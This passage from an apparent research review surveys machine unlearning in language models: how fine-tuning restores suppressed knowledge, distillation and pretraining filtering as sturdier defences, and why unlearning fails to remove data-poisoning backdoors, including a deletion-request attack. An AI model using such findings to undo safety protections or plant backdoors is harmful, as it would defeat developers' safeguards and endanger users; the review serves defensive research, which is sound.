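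For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Retraining on T still brought back most of V even when RMU was set so high that accuracy on the material to keep fell to 25%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much survived, because the questions were multiple choice and a model can get some right by guessing. If the original model scored 80% and guessing gives 25%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from the guessing score to the original score.

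The results differed for facts added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birth years and then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. This is only one dataset, but most backdoor experiments also install the backdoor by fine-tuning, so removal methods that work in those experiments may do worse on a backdoor that entered during pretraining.

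The retraining test can show that information remains but can't prove that it is gone. A model might hide each fact in a different way, so that retraining it on some facts would not uncover the others. To make recovery harder, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some people's birthdays and keep others. Retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test is also unsuitable for skills, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next.

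### Later unlearning methods

Little had changed by 2026. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) cites nine studies as evidence that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

Newer methods slow relearning. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a model took 820 steps to regain 90% of its original performance, compared with 290 after unlearning with an older method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test and reports lower accuracy on the held-out facts, even when the models compared had the same accuracy after unlearning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the new method resisted relearning better than three common ones but not as well as retraining from scratch. *BLADE* (2026) almost eliminated leaks of the targeted facts in ordinary questioning,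 but one pass of training on those facts still weakened the unlearning. The last two tests retrained the models on the forgotten facts themselves, so some of the recovery was new learning.

A model can also seem to resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. Some versions regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. To avoid giving such models high scores, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiply a model's safety score by its ability score throughout an attack. By that measure, the model protected with TAR ranked last of 11.

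Suppressed knowledge can return even without an attacker. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that harmless instruction data brought back some forgotten facts, though it contained none of them. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on a dangerous topic, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles.

This fragility may arise because unlearning leaves the weights at a point where small changes to them have large effects, an explanation that *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) gives for one common method. Training the model to behave the same way after small changes to its weights makes relearning harder. Path-Aware Minimization applied a similar idea to backdoors in image classifiers.

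### Training a fresh model on the outputs

Existing unlearning methods may fail only because they don't make the model behave enough like one that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by making the two kinds of model behave almost identically. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages.

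The two models now behaved almost identically, but the formerly bilingual one relearned Korean much faster. The researchers also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model in the same way. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied. All three models gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must have come from the weights that the bilingual model had kept. Kim and colleagues' definition of backdoor removal is also based only on comparing outputs, so a model could meet it and still relearn the backdoor quickly.

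Developers who want to unlearn something don't normally have a model that never knew it. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress a model's Korean, then trained a fresh model on that model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model kept the wanted abilities and relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the language.

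Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried starting from damaged weights:

> starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

The weights don't change when α is 0, and less of the old model remains as α approaches 1. The damaged model then learns to copy the suppressed one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the wanted material. A higher α gave more resistance to relearning but required more training. At the strongest setting, the model withstood 500-step attacks about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

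The results were less impressive on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. With α at 0.25, the procedure made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between safety and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

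### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid unlearning by removing the relevant documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

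The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier protections had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, presumably because the models had never learned it.

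| Approach | Retraining withstood | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | Several hundred steps or fewer | A short round of fine-tuning |
| Distillation from damaged weights | 500 steps, on a 100-million-parameter model | 60% to 80% of the computation for retraining |
| Filtering before training | 10,000 steps, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Under 1% extra computation, but only for a model trained from scratch |

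The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the models, data and batch sizes differed. Lee and colleagues also stopped at 500 steps, so their method might withstand more.

Even 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the filtered models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the public set of questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

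Filtering also has two weaknesses that more training data wouldn't fix. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply what they lacked. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together. The second weakness is that filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, while general tendencies don't depend on any particular document.

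### Unlearning poisoned data

A backdoor also comes from a small share of the training data, so a developer who finds the poisoned examples might expect unlearning to remove it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one all the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training.

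In one experiment, GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. A trigger word, such as "Disney", made it give the attacker's answer. None of the six methods with reported results removed this backdoor.

Unlearning worked better on some other kinds of poison. One attack, designed to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy, reduced it to 81.7%. Further training on the clean data raised accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained from scratch. *MUBox* (2025) also found that the success of unlearning on image classifiers varied greatly with the type of attack.

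Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on much simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean examples do, so undoing their effect takes more training. The second is that poisoned and clean examples move the weights in almost perpendicular directions. This resembles the case of unrelated gradients in the one-step calculation, where clean training neither weakens nor strengthens the backdoor.

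These failures seem to conflict with *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, where 20 steps were enough to suppress a known backdoor. A difference in training examples probably explains this. Most of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested either train on clean data or push the model away from the poisoned answers. The examples in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* paired the trigger with the right continuation, so training on them directly counteracted the backdoor. A developer who has found the poisoned examples would therefore probably do better to correct their answers and train on them than to treat them as data to delete.

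In practice, the developer may find only some of the poisoned examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse rapidly when the developer has identified fewer than 80% of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch then fails, because the remaining poisoned examples install the trigger again. This is a serious problem for large language models, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the training data.

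Deleting only some of the poisoned training data can activate an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who plants training examples that together have almost no effect on the model. The attacker then asks the developer to delete some of them, as if exercising a privacy right, and the rest then cause the model to make the mistakes the attacker intended.

Someone who downloads a model usually has none of its training data. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) instead use a small set of new examples with the suspected kind of corruption. They fine-tune the model on these examples, which strengthens the corruption, then subtract a multiple of the resulting change from the original weights. This nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to the models. As with installing and unlearning a second backdoor, the remover has to guess what kind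 of behaviour was installed.

### How far the comparison holds

The largest difference between removing knowledge and removing a backdoor is who can restore what was removed. Even after perfect unlearning, an attacker can teach a model biology again from textbooks and papers, as they could with a locked skill. But the connection between an arbitrary trigger and its payload exists only in the model and in the installer's records. Once it is gone from the weights, only someone who already knew the trigger could rebuild the same backdoor, and the installer would have to get new poisoned data into the model's training to do so.

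Unlearning and backdoor removal also differ in how much there is to find. Knowledge affects a model's answers to many questions, including ones the developer didn't think to test. A backdoor with a single trigger leaves less to find, and anyone who knows the trigger can test it directly. If the trigger is unknown, removal is harder than unlearning usually is, because in unlearning the developer at least knows which subject to remove.

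Deeb and Roger's test could be adapted to backdoors. Researchers could install many backdoors with random triggers in one model, remove them all, retrain the model on some, and check whether the others come back. Random triggers meet the test's main requirement, because nobody can guess one from another. Retraining on some backdoors might well restore others, since removing some also removes others. But the test would only help to evaluate a removal method, because a company that suspects its model has one unknown backdoor has no others to train on.

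The unlearning results give anyone cleaning a model a reason to test it again after any later fine-tuning, even on harmless data. They also support distillation as a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, as long as the trigger is too rare to appear in the prompts given to the old model. But Lee and colleagues did not test this on backdoors, and distillation costs most of what retraining would, which few people who download a model could afford.

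Unlearning usually fails within several hundred steps, and a lock is unlikely to last longer because it also has to preserve the ability for approved users. Keeping the locked subject secret wouldn't help the developer much. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that outsiders can often use just a model's text output to reconstruct which questions its developer made it forget.

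For factual knowledge, a developer could instead filter the subject out of the training data and give approved users the relevant documents to put in their prompts. The public weights would then contain little knowledge of the subject to unlock. Anyone else who obtained the documents would get the same help from the model, but they would also have the documents themselves.
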